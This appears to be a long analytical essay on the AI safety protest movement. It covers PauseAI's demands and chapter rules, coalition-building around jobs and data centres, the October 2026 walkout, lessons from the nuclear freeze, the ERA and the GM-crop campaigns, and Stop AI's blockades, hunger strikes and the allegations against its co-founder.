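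This answers much of Leicht's worry about demands that go out of date. It is less convincing as a guarantee against harmful laws, and Elmore herself gave a counterexample. If a pause limits the computation companies can use for training while researchers keep finding more efficient methods, the first big training run after the pause could produce a sudden jump in ability. She suggested that regulators could raise the limit in scheduled steps, and she still expected a pause to do more good than harm. But scheduled steps are a more complicated request than "pause", and by her own reasoning each added complication makes legislators more likely to get the policy wrong.

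People could also misread the message in other ways. A law that only stopped companies from releasing new models, an outcome that worries Leicht, would look like a pause to most people. "Pause" is probably harder to misread than the alternatives, but someone still has to check whether a bill's text matches the movement's purpose and announce the result.

A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's essay suggested that PauseAI make clear to outsiders who speaks for it. Politicians could then ask that person whether a bill met the movement's demand, and companies would find it harder to claim the movement's support for a weak bill. The German chapter already directs policymakers to a single lobbyist.

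### Building on what people already feel

Supporters of a broad coalition doubt that a message about superintelligence will reach enough people, however well campaigners design it. Message tests provide some evidence for this view. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about various harms from AI. Extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, which draws on a test with 1,063 people, likewise finds that concern rises when messages deal with nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. One explanation in the full paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), is that people avoid reminders of their own death.

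These tests recorded what people said but did not track what they later did. They also came before the surge in PauseAI's sign-ups. That surge suggests that fear of extinction can move some people to act, but the coalition's supporters are asking what could move millions.

Their answer, which Transformer set out in April 2026, is to start with jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing alliances for the advocacy group Humans First, said people feel these problems now, which "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. He blames these grievances on a single cause, a small group of executives and investors who are gathering enormous power and answer to nobody. He argued that organisers should put the people AI has already hurt at the centre, because they will fight hardest. The AI safety movement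 alone will never match the industry's money and influence, so it needs allies with power of their own.

John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, worries most about extinction but thinks campaigners have to reach the subject by "side roads". The article describes an imaginary Ohio family of the sort he wants to reach. The father is uneasy about AI at work, a developer is building a data centre behind the local school, a teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and an older child wants to leave college for a job in construction. Sherman would approach the family about any of these worries. He also wants to make unsafe AI bad for business, which would involve customers and investors as well as voters.

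Social Change Lab reached a similar position from its research on other movements. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, describe a civil society response that is small, concentrated in richer countries and split between people who work on present harms and people who worry about extinction. They want funders to support decentralised public mobilisation. In a passage quoted by Transformer, they write that movements could press for action on "multiple existing and emerging concerns". In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, the group named some of the protests and grievances that campaigners could bring together, including the Hollywood strikes of 2023, protests by Google workers against a Pentagon project, and wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors.

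Climate campaigners did something like this, but they share an overall goal, and the plan is weakest on that point. Rogers told Transformer that the climate movement's very different groups hold together because they agree on slowing and reversing warming. She wondered whether people worried about AI could ever agree on an overall goal, and suggested that regular meetings between the groups might help. McCoy's goal of curbing unaccountable power could unite most of them. But a government could greatly reduce the power of the largest AI companies' owners by breaking up the companies, and still leave several smaller ones racing to build superintelligence.

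Some coalitions have already formed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a declaration of AI priorities whose supporters included Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders, labour unions and a conservative think tank. Its headings, such as "Keeping Humans In Charge", are broad enough to suit all of them. The newspaper noted that the new allies may not share the safety movement's most extreme fears. The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, which began in 2026, has a more specific aim, a bilateral treaty on AI. Its members include two unions of about 1,000 people each and an effective altruism group at Carnegie Mellon University. The coalition is too new to show whether union members will campaign for a treaty as readily as they would for their jobs.

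Transformer's article acknowledges that safety advocates "may just need to cede enough control of their narrative" to make use of the public's anger.

### Who should choose the goals

Some advocates do not see that as a drawback, because they believe that if AI could kill everyone, the public has a right to decide whether and how companies develop it. In their view, a few experts have no better claim to make that decision than a few executives. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded an accelerator for people who make videos about AI safety, objects that people like him have little voice in the field.

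There is also a practical argument that wide public oversight would check people who gain power over AI, since they tend to abandon their promises. Rogers adds that technical and policy specialists underestimate how well ordinary people can understand complicated subjects. Some advocates go further and say that if democracies are not yet good enough to govern AI, nobody should build the most powerful systems until they are.

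This is a strong objection to letting experts decide alone, and it changes how much we should value the ability to control a movement. If the public should choose the goals, founders who hold a movement to their original plan are doing something wrong. But that doesn't mean the movement's members should choose the goals, because they aren't a representative sample of the public. An election or an assembly of citizens chosen by lot represents the public better.

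Safety advocates who accept the democratic argument must also be ready for the public to give an answer they dislike. In a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll cited by Transformer, every demographic group put extinction last among its concerns about AI. Few advocates seem ready to accept that ranking. Some who want the public to govern AI have already decided that the public should demand an international treaty and rules as strict as those for nuclear weapons research.

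### If a movement is coming anyway

PauseAI and the coalition builders both argue that people angry about AI will organise whatever safety advocates do. Elmore wrote in 2023 that AI would become a political issue with or without them, and that if they kept quiet the public would hear only from companies and politicians. McCoy expects Congress to legislate and thinks the constituencies that take part will shape the result. Da Rui and Fournes fear that without an organised movement, people will express their concern in more hostile ways and make anyone who worries about AI look dangerous. A speaker at PauseAI US's 2026 conference called the public mood an avalanche of outrage that campaigners cannot entirely control but can perhaps aim.

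Public anger about AI is real. In an NBC News poll from early 2026, American voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their net opinion of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had already turned some of that anger into a bill. This weakens Leicht's charge that the field is "summoning spirits it cannot control", because people would still be angry if the field refused to organise them. His warnings about astroturfing and shared blame still apply.

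The argument also shows only that safety advocates have a reason to take part, not that they could steer the movement. Da Rui and Fournes think a clear demand makes steering possible. Everyone can see when someone has swapped a precise demand for a weaker one, so a company or party would find the movement harder to capture. They contrast this with Occupy Wall Street, whose members shared a sense of dissent but had no clear demand. PauseAI also has rules that bind its chapters to a common message. But neither the demand nor the rules give PauseAI any power over the rest of the angry public, who by its own argument will organise anyway.

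Sanders's bill, with its clause about existential risks, may be the best example of safety advocates influencing a populist campaign. He introduced it a month after he met Yudkowsky and Soares in Berkeley. If that meeting is what influenced him, two experts changed the campaign's direction by talking to a senator, without recruiting any of his supporters.

The London march of February 2026 is a more direct test because PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug took part in equal numbers, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. Da Rui and Fournes report that people who had come because of present-day harms converged on a pause "of their own accord" at the assembly that followed. One attendee disputes this, saying that tables of about eight people discussed their worries, one person from each table listed them, and nobody seemed to change their mind. The groups had agreed on the demand for a pause before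 the march began. So organisers did some steering by negotiating with each other, but their agreement did not carry over to the march that Pull the Plug called for December.

PauseAI's own membership is also mixed. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The chapter still focuses on extinction when it talks to politicians and journalists, which suggests that a small leadership can keep to a message that many members would not have chosen. This is probably easier while the chapter is small and its members have few competing groups to join.

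Leaders have their own reasons to talk about risks other than extinction. The person who disputed the account of the London assembly also complained that a PauseAI representative had given a speech during the march without mentioning extinction. Transformer reported that Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, warned the marchers about autonomous weapons, which Social Change Lab had found most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. PauseAI has since run a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which uses worries about employment to start conversations about catastrophe. In France, the campaign brought in six partner organisations and more than seventy personal testimonies.

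## Can a movement be kept to its agreed goals?

PauseAI's jobs campaign brings in people who are worried about work, hoping they will end up asking for a pause. For this to succeed, PauseAI has to hold its chapters and volunteers to a goal that many of them did not join for. Da Rui and Fournes list drift and capture among the ways their movement could fail, but they rate both as "reversible by design", based mostly on a handful of rules.

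### PauseAI's rules

PauseAI is a federation whose national chapters run their own work. A small global team maintains their shared mission statement, values, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. Chapters may add to these documents but not contradict them. Da Rui and Fournes compare the arrangement to an octopus, which has most of its neurons in its arms, so each arm can react to what it touches without input from the brain.

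The federation's charter helps when a chapter openly changes its aim. If a chapter stopped calling for a pause and began campaigning for a ban on AI in schools, the global team could show that it had broken its agreement. A change of emphasis is harder to catch, because a chapter could talk only about jobs for two years without contradicting the charter, as long as it never disowned the treaty.

The global team can enforce the charter by revoking a chapter's brand licence, which takes away the PauseAI name. Losing the name would probably end a new group with a few volunteers and no reputation of its own. The threat is weakest against established chapters, which could survive the loss and whose departure would hurt most. PauseAI France, for example, has more than a hundred paying members, pays its own staff and started ten local groups in about six months. Without the licence it would need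 a new name, but it could keep its members, money and partners.

PauseAI is taking ownership of the web domains and social media accounts that its chapters use. This work was incomplete when da Rui and Fournes described it in mid-2026. Until it is finished, an expelled chapter could rename its accounts and keep addressing the same followers.

Every PauseAI member signs a code of conduct, which makes it clear who belongs. PauseAI can disown a member who breaks the code, and if a troublemaker never signed it, PauseAI can tell reporters so. But the code can't regulate what members care about, so it doesn't help if most of a chapter gradually loses interest in superintelligence.

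The rules also require local groups to refer regional reporters to their national chapter, and chapters to refer important press requests to the global communications director. This should stop an inexperienced volunteer from redefining the cause on national television, but it doesn't prevent a reporter from approaching someone at a march.

These rules don't bind anyone outside the federation. The most awkward case is PauseAI US, which has the same name. One commenter on the essay argued that the public will credit or blame each organisation for what the other does, and that a disclaimer won't prevent this, though a name change might. PauseAI can't control its allies either. According to Transformer, Fournes told the crowd at the London march in February that the groups there did "not agree on everything" but had all concluded that AI should slow down. Pull the Plug, the co-organiser, wants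 legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI, and those assemblies might not choose a pause.

The rules also do little to restrain the global team itself. Until December 2025, a leadership group of about twenty people, with different members at each meeting, decided PauseAI's direction. A small executive team now decides it, reporting to a board and advised by senior volunteers. This makes it easier both to keep to one course and to change it. If the executives decided to stop calling for a pause, they could use the brand licence to make the chapters follow. When a commenter raised the danger of co-optation, someone replying for PauseAI said that the current structure offers "some safeguards" and that the people in charge had shown their commitment, though there might be more to do.

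The global team also needs steady funding. In mid-2026 it had enough money to last until October, and it needed $300,000 a year to keep its executives and hold two conferences. If it closed, the stronger chapters could carry on, but nobody would enforce the charter.

Some of a movement's best protection comes from experienced members rather than rules. A volunteer proposed guidelines for ethical investors that would take account of how much a company adds to catastrophic risk. A director of PauseAI Australia thought the idea had potential and took it to a meeting of chapter representatives. Within minutes, someone who had worked on climate campaigns warned that industry could turn such a scheme into a sham, and gave examples from greenwashing, in which companies claim environmental virtues they don't have. PauseAI was lucky to have that person in the meeting, because a young movement that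 recruits quickly will have few members with that kind of experience.

### Recruiting on one issue to campaign on another

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the November 2025 paper on messages about AI risk, recommends the kind of recruitment that makes drift more likely. Three of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation or the Centre for Future Generations, which campaign or advise on AI, and the fourth works for the communications agency Blue State. They asked Americans to compare 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw a typical message about three times. Unlike an ordinary rating scale, this method doesn't let people call everything important.

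Messages about jobs did best on average, followed closely by messages about children, which also varied least in their appeal. Existential risk came last overall, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. That could matter to organisers, who often recruit on campuses.

The test only compared the 18 messages with each other, so even the top one, about jobs, could be weak. People in the focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw politics as the answer, because they felt it was up to them to retrain. A jobs message might therefore get people's attention without getting them to come to a meeting.

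The paper then tries to connect these worries to catastrophic risk. If suicides linked to chatbots outrage the public, legislators could respond by requiring safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. The paper argues that governments could later use the same measures against larger dangers. It calls this a "spillover" and admits that it is not guaranteed, because legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots.

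The spillover seems plausible for some measures and doubtful for others. A law that protects whistleblowers helps both an engineer worried about a chatbot's effect on teenagers and one who thinks a model is trying to escape. Safety tests are more specific. Inspectors who can test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm would need different tests, and probably different staff, to find out whether a model can copy itself to another company's computers. Someone would have to keep asking for those tests after the public had got what it wanted.

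PauseAI Australia's director estimated that about half of its recruits care more about other complaints than about extinction, though this is one person's impression of one small chapter. The director also said there is a real risk of the group becoming "an anti-AI vehicle". To guard against this, its representatives stick to the facts when politicians bring up data centres, and then return to extinction.

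The French part of the jobs campaign looks successful by the usual measures. *Le Monde* publicised the chapter's survey, and supporters demonstrated in three cities at once and sent an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers. These measures reflect recruitment. PauseAI would also need to know how many of the people who joined because of their jobs were asking for a pause six months later.

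A narrow demand can bring people in too. About 400 people joined a San Francisco march organised by Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, in July 2026, according to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026). By Trazzi's count, nearly 200 had taken part in March. The group's only demand was that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to a pause if all the others did the same. Robin Sloan, a novelist who took part, admired how exact this was and wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general.

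Others in the crowd were angry about rents, layoffs and the environment, and one sign read "Stop slop". These other grievances did not have to be a problem, because someone angry about rent can support a pledge by chief executives without believing that AI will kill everyone.

The organisers, not the marchers, added to the demand. At their September march they asked for a pause and a global treaty, urged the city to declare an emergency and, as Africanews reported, called on employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs. They may have had good reasons, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just written that companies must slow down, and a conditional pledge may have looked like too small a request. But a charter that binds volunteers would not have prevented the change, because the organisers made it.

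### The walkout of October 2026

In October, Stop the AI Race joined a much larger coalition. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on Americans to walk out on Tuesday 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* described the demand as a halt to new AI development until ordinary people had more say in how AI is used, a share of the money it makes and better safety protections.

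That demand differs from PauseAI's. A government could give the public a say and a share of the profits without knowing how to control a superintelligence. Only the last condition deals with catastrophic risk, and it doesn't specify how strong the protections should be. As WTXL reported it, the demand also left out an international treaty, without which companies in other countries could carry on.

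The coalition had 18 partners about a week before the walkout, and Irreplaceable listed 22 a few days later. The partners included the youth-led climate group Sunrise Movement, the union National Nurses United, the Women's March and Food & Water Watch. Most of them had formed around other causes. Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US appeared on either list.

Organisers expected walkouts at more than 50 places. UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, citing the broadcaster France 24, reported protests in more than 50 cities, compared with 14 for PauseAI's protests in 2024. But the number of cities doesn't show how many people came, and without a national head count nobody can say whether the walkout was larger than the London marches.

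Catastrophic risk was prominent in the national message. Irreplaceable quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone. Its own text said the people building AI "say it could kill us all", then turned to jobs, the climate and surveillance. Attributing the warning to the industry made the coalition easier to join, because a nurses' union could repeat what AI researchers had said without taking a position on it.

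Local organisers raised other issues. In Tallahassee, students at Florida A&M University concentrated on surveillance, and one complained about software that rejects job applicants before a recruiter sees them. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* quoted an organiser at the Colorado School of Mines on cheating, climate justice and the job prospects of computer engineers. At the Denver rally, held outside the state's Public Utilities Commission, the organiser asked for a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres.

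Boston was closer to the national demand. David Green, an organiser there, called for a freeze until stronger safety measures and public oversight were in place, according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). But the president of the state teachers' association used his speech to ask for "schools, not screens". The Boston event also had its own sponsor, the Massachusetts AI Action Network, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). In the Bay Area, activists rallied outside OpenAI for a freeze and more thoughtful regulation by Congress, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

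None of the local reports from Florida, Colorado or Boston mentions extinction. Reporters choose what to quote, so speakers may have raised it. Still, this suggests that a national office can put a message on its website and have little influence over what local speakers say. The word "freeze" turned up almost everywhere, but in Denver it meant a state law about data centres as well as a halt to AI development.

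One day of protest is too short to show whether the partners will drift from their agreed goals. A better test would be whether they still mention catastrophic risk after a year, or after a legislature offers the climate groups the data centre limits they want.

### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze is probably the closest precedent for a movement built around a pause, but its history is less encouraging than Irreplaceable suggested when it presented the walkout as a sequel. In Irreplaceable's version, experts called the freeze naive, a million people filled Central Park in June 1982, and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink".

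In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wrote a short *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. She asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, together with the missiles and aircraft designed mainly to carry them. Both countries would stop at once and negotiate reductions later. Peace groups that had been campaigning against individual weapons could all support this, and in the autumn of 1982 voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that put it on the ballot.

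The New York rally of 12 June 1982 drew perhaps a million people. Its organisers called for a freeze and for money to be moved from arms to human needs, and the crowd included pacifists who wanted far more than Forsberg did. There is little sign that these wider aims diluted the campaign's demand, since the states that voted that autumn still voted on a mutual freeze.

Congress diluted Randall Forsberg's proposal for a nuclear weapons freeze. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution that made the freeze a national issue, but it asked the American and Soviet governments to "decide when and how" to achieve one, which left the timing open. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes that August. It passed another in May 1983, by 278 to 149, after members had added amendments, including one under which the freeze would lapse unless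 reductions followed within a specified period. The resolution was not binding, and the Senate never passed it. Later that May the House voted to fund the MX, a new missile of the kind Forsberg wanted to stop, with support from some members who had voted for the freeze.

David Meyer, who studies social movements, writes in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) that politicians took up the nuclear freeze because it was a popular way to criticise President Reagan, and that they turned a specific proposal into general support for arms control. The campaign gained respectable allies but lost control of what its demand meant. Reagan reopened talks on strategic weapons in 1982 and signed a treaty on medium-range missiles with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in 1987. But neither government froze its arsenal, and new American missiles arrived in Western Europe in late 1983.

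This is a serious problem for da Rui and Fournes's argument that a precise demand will protect a movement because everyone will notice if someone weakens it. Forsberg's demand was about as precise as a popular demand can be. Anyone could see the difference between her text and the House resolution, but the substitution still worked. After three years of work, campaigners had little reason to call their first win in Congress a defeat.

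A commenter on PauseAI's essay passed on a related worry from a private chat. Even after a movement wins a law, the industry may take over the agency that enforces it. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railways and which critics later accused of serving them. An AI regulator could end up protecting the largest companies from competition. In reply, PauseAI suggested looking for weak points in policy proposals with the organisations that draft them, before any become law. That is sensible, but it relies on outside organisations, which PauseAI's rules don't cover.

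### The Equal Rights Amendment

Congress approved the Equal Rights Amendment (ERA) to the American constitution in 1972. It would have stopped federal and state governments from denying equal rights on account of sex. Its wording was final, so nobody could water it down as Congress watered down the freeze. It needed ratification by 38 states and had 35 when time ran out in June 1982. During those ten years, its supporters could still choose what to tell people it meant.

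The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who supported the amendment and followed the campaign in Illinois, examined one of those choices in *Why We Lost the ERA* (1986). Opponents warned that the amendment would send drafted women into combat. Mansbridge thought supporters had a legally sound answer, which was that it probably wouldn't, because the Supreme Court usually defers to Congress and the armed forces on military matters. Many leading supporters instead agreed that it would and defended this, because they believed equal rights meant equal duties. Few legislators in the undecided states wanted to vote for sending women into combat.

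Mansbridge's explanation centres on what motivated volunteers. By the late 1970s courts were already striking down many laws that treated men and women differently, so the amendment would have had few immediate practical effects. But volunteers worked for it because they believed in equality and expected it to change a great deal. The amendment would have been easier to pass under a modest interpretation, but they would have had less to work for. The combat position also grew out of many separate choices by lawyers, speakers and activists, with no central body weighing its disadvantages and deciding to adopt it.

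The combat issue was only one cause of the defeat. The amendment also faced a well-organised conservative opposition and needed ratification by three-quarters of the states, which is very hard to achieve. But the case shows that loyalty to a goal can contribute to its defeat. A charter and a brand licence would not have helped, because these activists were the most faithful to what the movement had agreed. Their failing is closer to the one Leicht predicts, in which volunteers will not let leaders adjust a demand.

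PauseAI could face a similar choice if governments offered a treaty that banned the largest training runs but let companies keep improving smaller models. Policy specialists might call it the best available deal. Da Rui and Fournes could accept it without contradicting themselves, since they treat the pause as a means to an end. Accepting it would be harder for a volunteer like the software developer who wrote in the comments that he had quit his job in 2026 to work for PauseAI full time. People who make that kind of sacrifice are the least likely to drift toward complaints about data centres, but they may also be the least willing to compromise.

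### Genetically modified crops

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops won a halt to a new and profitable technology, which is what AI protesters want. They did it without a common charter. The campaigners included environmental groups, consumer organisations, farmers and religious groups, and their demands ranged from food labels to a permanent ban.

Before 1996 few Europeans paid GM crops much attention. That year the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, and the crops began to arrive from America. In February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep named Dolly. These events made people suspicious of what scientists and officials told them about food and biology, though none of them was evidence that GM food was dangerous. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33%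 to 51% in Britain. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products, and several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved.

In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals of GM products until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing them. Their announcement turned the campaigners' mixed demands into a pause with a condition. The EU met the condition by passing laws in 2003, and approvals resumed the next year. Yet in 2018 European farmers still planted only about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

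By then the safety argument against GM crops had weakened. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 25 years of EU-funded research and concluded that GM plants are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. In 2013 Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist, publicly apologised for having helped to destroy trial crops in the 1990s. The big environmental groups did not follow him. In 2016 more than a hundred Nobel laureates asked Greenpeace to stop opposing GM crops, especially golden rice, which scientists had engineered to provide vitamin A, but Greenpeace refused. In 2024 a Philippine court halted the growing of golden rice after Greenpeace and local groups sued.

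*Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), Rachel Schurman and William Munro's study of the activists, gives one reason for this persistence. Many of the campaign's founders objected to corporate control of farming and to patents on living things as much as to health risks, so a study that found the food safe to eat did not answer all their objections.

Members of the public may be easier to persuade. In *Conversion messages and attitude change* (2019), Benjamin Lyons and colleagues tested this on American adults with a recorded speech by Lynas. Hearing him explain why he had changed his mind improved attitudes to GM food more than hearing him only argue for it. European law has changed slowly. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that crops made with newer gene-editing methods fall under the GM rules. The Commission proposed looser rules for many of these crops in 2023, but more than two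 years later the proposal was still not law.

For AI, this history suggests that a broad coalition might keep a pause going after the official reason for it had gone. Under PauseAI's charter, the pause would end once binding international safety standards were in place. Artists who object to companies using their work without payment, or unions that object to automation, would have no reason to stop campaigning then. Some safety advocates would consider this a minor harm, since they fear a pause that ends too early far more than one that lasts too long. But the harm would be serious if the pause held back AI that could have cured diseases.

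### What rules can prevent

PauseAI's rules should work fairly well against a chapter that takes up another cause, a volunteer who improvises on television or a faction that joins to take over. They all want something the global team controls, such as the name or access to the press. But the members of Congress who rewrote the nuclear freeze needed nothing like that from Forsberg, and the organiser in Denver who asked for limits on data centres did not need permission from Stop the AI Race.

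A movement's main defence against outsiders is to say publicly when a bill or an ally does not meet its demand. That would be easier if it had published its minimum terms before any bill appeared, for example that a pause must cover models companies use internally as well as those they release. The movement would also have to be willing to criticise friendly politicians just as they offered it a victory, which the freeze campaign's experience suggests is very hard.

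Rules that protect a movement's goal also make that goal harder to correct. PauseAI is open to other policies in principle. It could also agree now on what evidence would change its demand, while it is still small enough for most of its organisers to discuss the question together.

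## What happens when activists make mistakes or turn violent

Even a movement that keeps its members to an agreed demand can be harmed by what one of them does. The more people take part, the more likely one of them is to do something harmful. This is the simplest argument for a small campaign, and it can be written as a formula.

### The odds of a slip-up

Suppose each of n people has the same chance p of a serious slip-up in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them has one is (1−p)^n, so the chance of at least one is 1−(1−p)^n. That is 18% for ten prominent people with a 2% chance each, and 39% for a movement of 5,000 members with a 0.01% chance each. The movement is about twice as likely as the prominent group to have a slip-up, even though each member is 200 times less likely to cause one than a prominent person is.

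These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show how the chance rises with membership. If the same movement grew to 50,000 equally careful members, the chance would exceed 99%. Organisers who hope for a very large movement should therefore expect slip-ups and decide in advance how to respond.

The formula doesn't measure harm, which also depends on how serious each slip-up is. On the same invented figures, the prominent people cause an average of 0.2 slip-ups a year and the movement causes 0.5. The small campaign therefore suffers more harm if a prominent person's slip-up does more than 2.5 times the damage of a member's. That seems quite possible, since few people will hear about a volunteer who gets a fact wrong at a street stall. Harm also depends on whom the public blames, because an act hurts a campaign only if people connect the two.

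The assumption that people behave independently is also doubtful, because members influence each other. Talking often about non-violence may make all of them safer, and repeatedly saying that time has run out may make all of them more dangerous. Even n is hard to define, since for this purpose it includes everyone whom outsiders might link to the campaign. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home in April 2026 belonged to no protest group, but he had posted on the public forums of two such groups.

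### Deciding for everybody else

Some harmful acts come from disagreement rather than a lapse, when people who share a goal disagree about whether a tactic would help and one of them goes ahead. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any member of a group can act alone, the person most optimistic about the act decides for all of them, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated its benefits.

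For example, suppose five protest groups are each considering whether to blockade an AI company. The blockade would do slight harm, but each group has a 16% chance of misjudging it as helpful. The chance that at least one group goes ahead is 1−0.84^5, or 58%. All five groups then bear the harm, although each had an 84% chance of judging correctly.

The formula is the same as for slip-ups, but the remedy is different. Vetting and training can reduce slip-ups, but they don't stop a well-meaning group from thinking hard and still reaching the wrong answer. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a principle of conformity, under which people give weight to what others in the same position think before acting alone. They might share their information, take a vote or defer to the middle opinion.

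This principle can block new tactics. Conformity protects a group against its most optimistic members, but it doesn't help when most of the group is too cautious. Many AI safety researchers in 2023 doubted that protests had any place in their field, so a vote among them might well have stopped Elmore from holding any.

AI safety advocates have already argued about who may act alone. In February 2024 Elmore's group protested outside OpenAI. She had planned a general demonstration, then added a specific demand after OpenAI loosened its usage policy's limits on military work and took a Pentagon contract. Her press release falsely stated that OpenAI had broken its charter, the company's founding statement of principles, which was a much more serious accusation than changing a usage policy.

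Elmore explained that she had started calling both documents the "charter" while drafting, so her proofreaders saw nothing odd. When she noticed the error, she spent hours correcting the text wherever it had appeared, added notes about the mistake and told the protesters' group chat. She kept the demand about military work. Mikhail Samin, who attended the protest, thought her response was not enough. He wrote a document that she read as accusing her of misleading the press and the effective altruism community, to which they both had ties. He wanted that community to have some way to prevent such "unilateral action".

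Elmore refused such oversight, arguing that PauseAI US was not an effective altruism organisation and did not need that community's approval. But she did arrange for her first employee to check all future press material. That was probably the better remedy, since a second reader who knew the subject could have caught the drafting error. The quarrel seems to have stayed mostly inside the field, and it damaged relations between advocates more than their standing with the public.

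### The split over breaking the law

The disagreement over blockades is closer to what Bostrom and his co-authors had in mind. PauseAI asks volunteers to sign a commitment to remain non-violent and obey the law. It counts damage to property as violence and does not let volunteers chain themselves to doors, barricade gates or trespass. Fournes has described its usual protest as people standing in one place and perhaps giving a speech.

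Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had met through PauseAI, found this too timid and wanted civil disobedience, meaning open and peaceful lawbreaking. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Fortune. In 2024 the two founded Stop AI, which wants a permanent international ban on developing AI. Its organisers drew on Gene Sharp's *The Methods of Nonviolent Action* (1973), a catalogue of tactics that includes sit-ins and deliberately going to jail.

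Expelling them kept PauseAI's own record clean, but it also meant that PauseAI could no longer restrain them.

On 22 February 2025 members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting on the pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move. In 2026 a jury convicted one of them, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespassing, unlawful assembly, interfering with a business and refusing to disperse, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters "can endanger public safety as a means to an end".

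Kaufmyn argued that she broke the law to prevent a greater harm, and Stuart Russell testified for her, but they did not persuade the jury. Her lawyer told Gazetteer SF that the judge later dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of free speech concerns (*Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

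About 20 people came to hear Stop AI announce the sentence outside City Hall. But when Kaufmyn went to jail in August, the story reached readers in India through NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta To*, which relayed a Guardian report. David Krueger suggested in the article that history might remember her as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". The blockade led to a criminal record, a prosecutor's warning about public safety, and more publicity than most lawful protests by a group this size receive. It is hard to say whether the publicity outweighed the record and the warning, because this evidence doesn't show what readers thought of her.

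### The hunger strikes

In September 2025, Reichstadter tried a different tactic, a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. For 30 days he took only vitamins and electrolytes, demanding that the company stop what he called its "reckless actions". His strike inspired Trazzi to start one at Google DeepMind a few days later, and activists in India fasted as well. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Business Insider and The Verge covered the protests, but neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind responded.

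A hunger strike is risky for the striker, and some people find it manipulative or alarming. But it doesn't block anyone's way to work, and critics can't easily call it a threat to the public. The strikes may also have helped build the movement, since Trazzi went on to organise the San Francisco marches of 2026. But they failed by the only measure the strikers had chosen, which was whether the companies changed course.

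### The threat allegations against Stop AI's co-founder

Stop AI had been committed to non-violence from the start, and Kirchner had often endorsed this in public. His friends said he was under great strain because he believed superintelligent AI was close and would kill almost everyone, including his sister.

Most of what is known about the events of November 2025 comes from other members of the group. Kaufmyn and Matthew Hall, whom Stop AI had elected as leader a few weeks earlier, told The Atlantic that Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting after an argument about the wording of a message. Hall said that Kirchner demanded access to the group's money that evening and, when Hall refused, punched him several times in the head. According to Hall, Kirchner apologised the next day but said that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Reporters could not reach Kirchner for comment.

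Members called the police, who seem to have taken no action. Kirchner then missed a court hearing over an earlier blockade, and members who went to his flat found it unlocked and empty, with his laptop and phone still there. They alerted the police again and warned the AI companies. Stop AI expelled him and said publicly that he might be a danger to himself or others, but that it knew of no specific threat.

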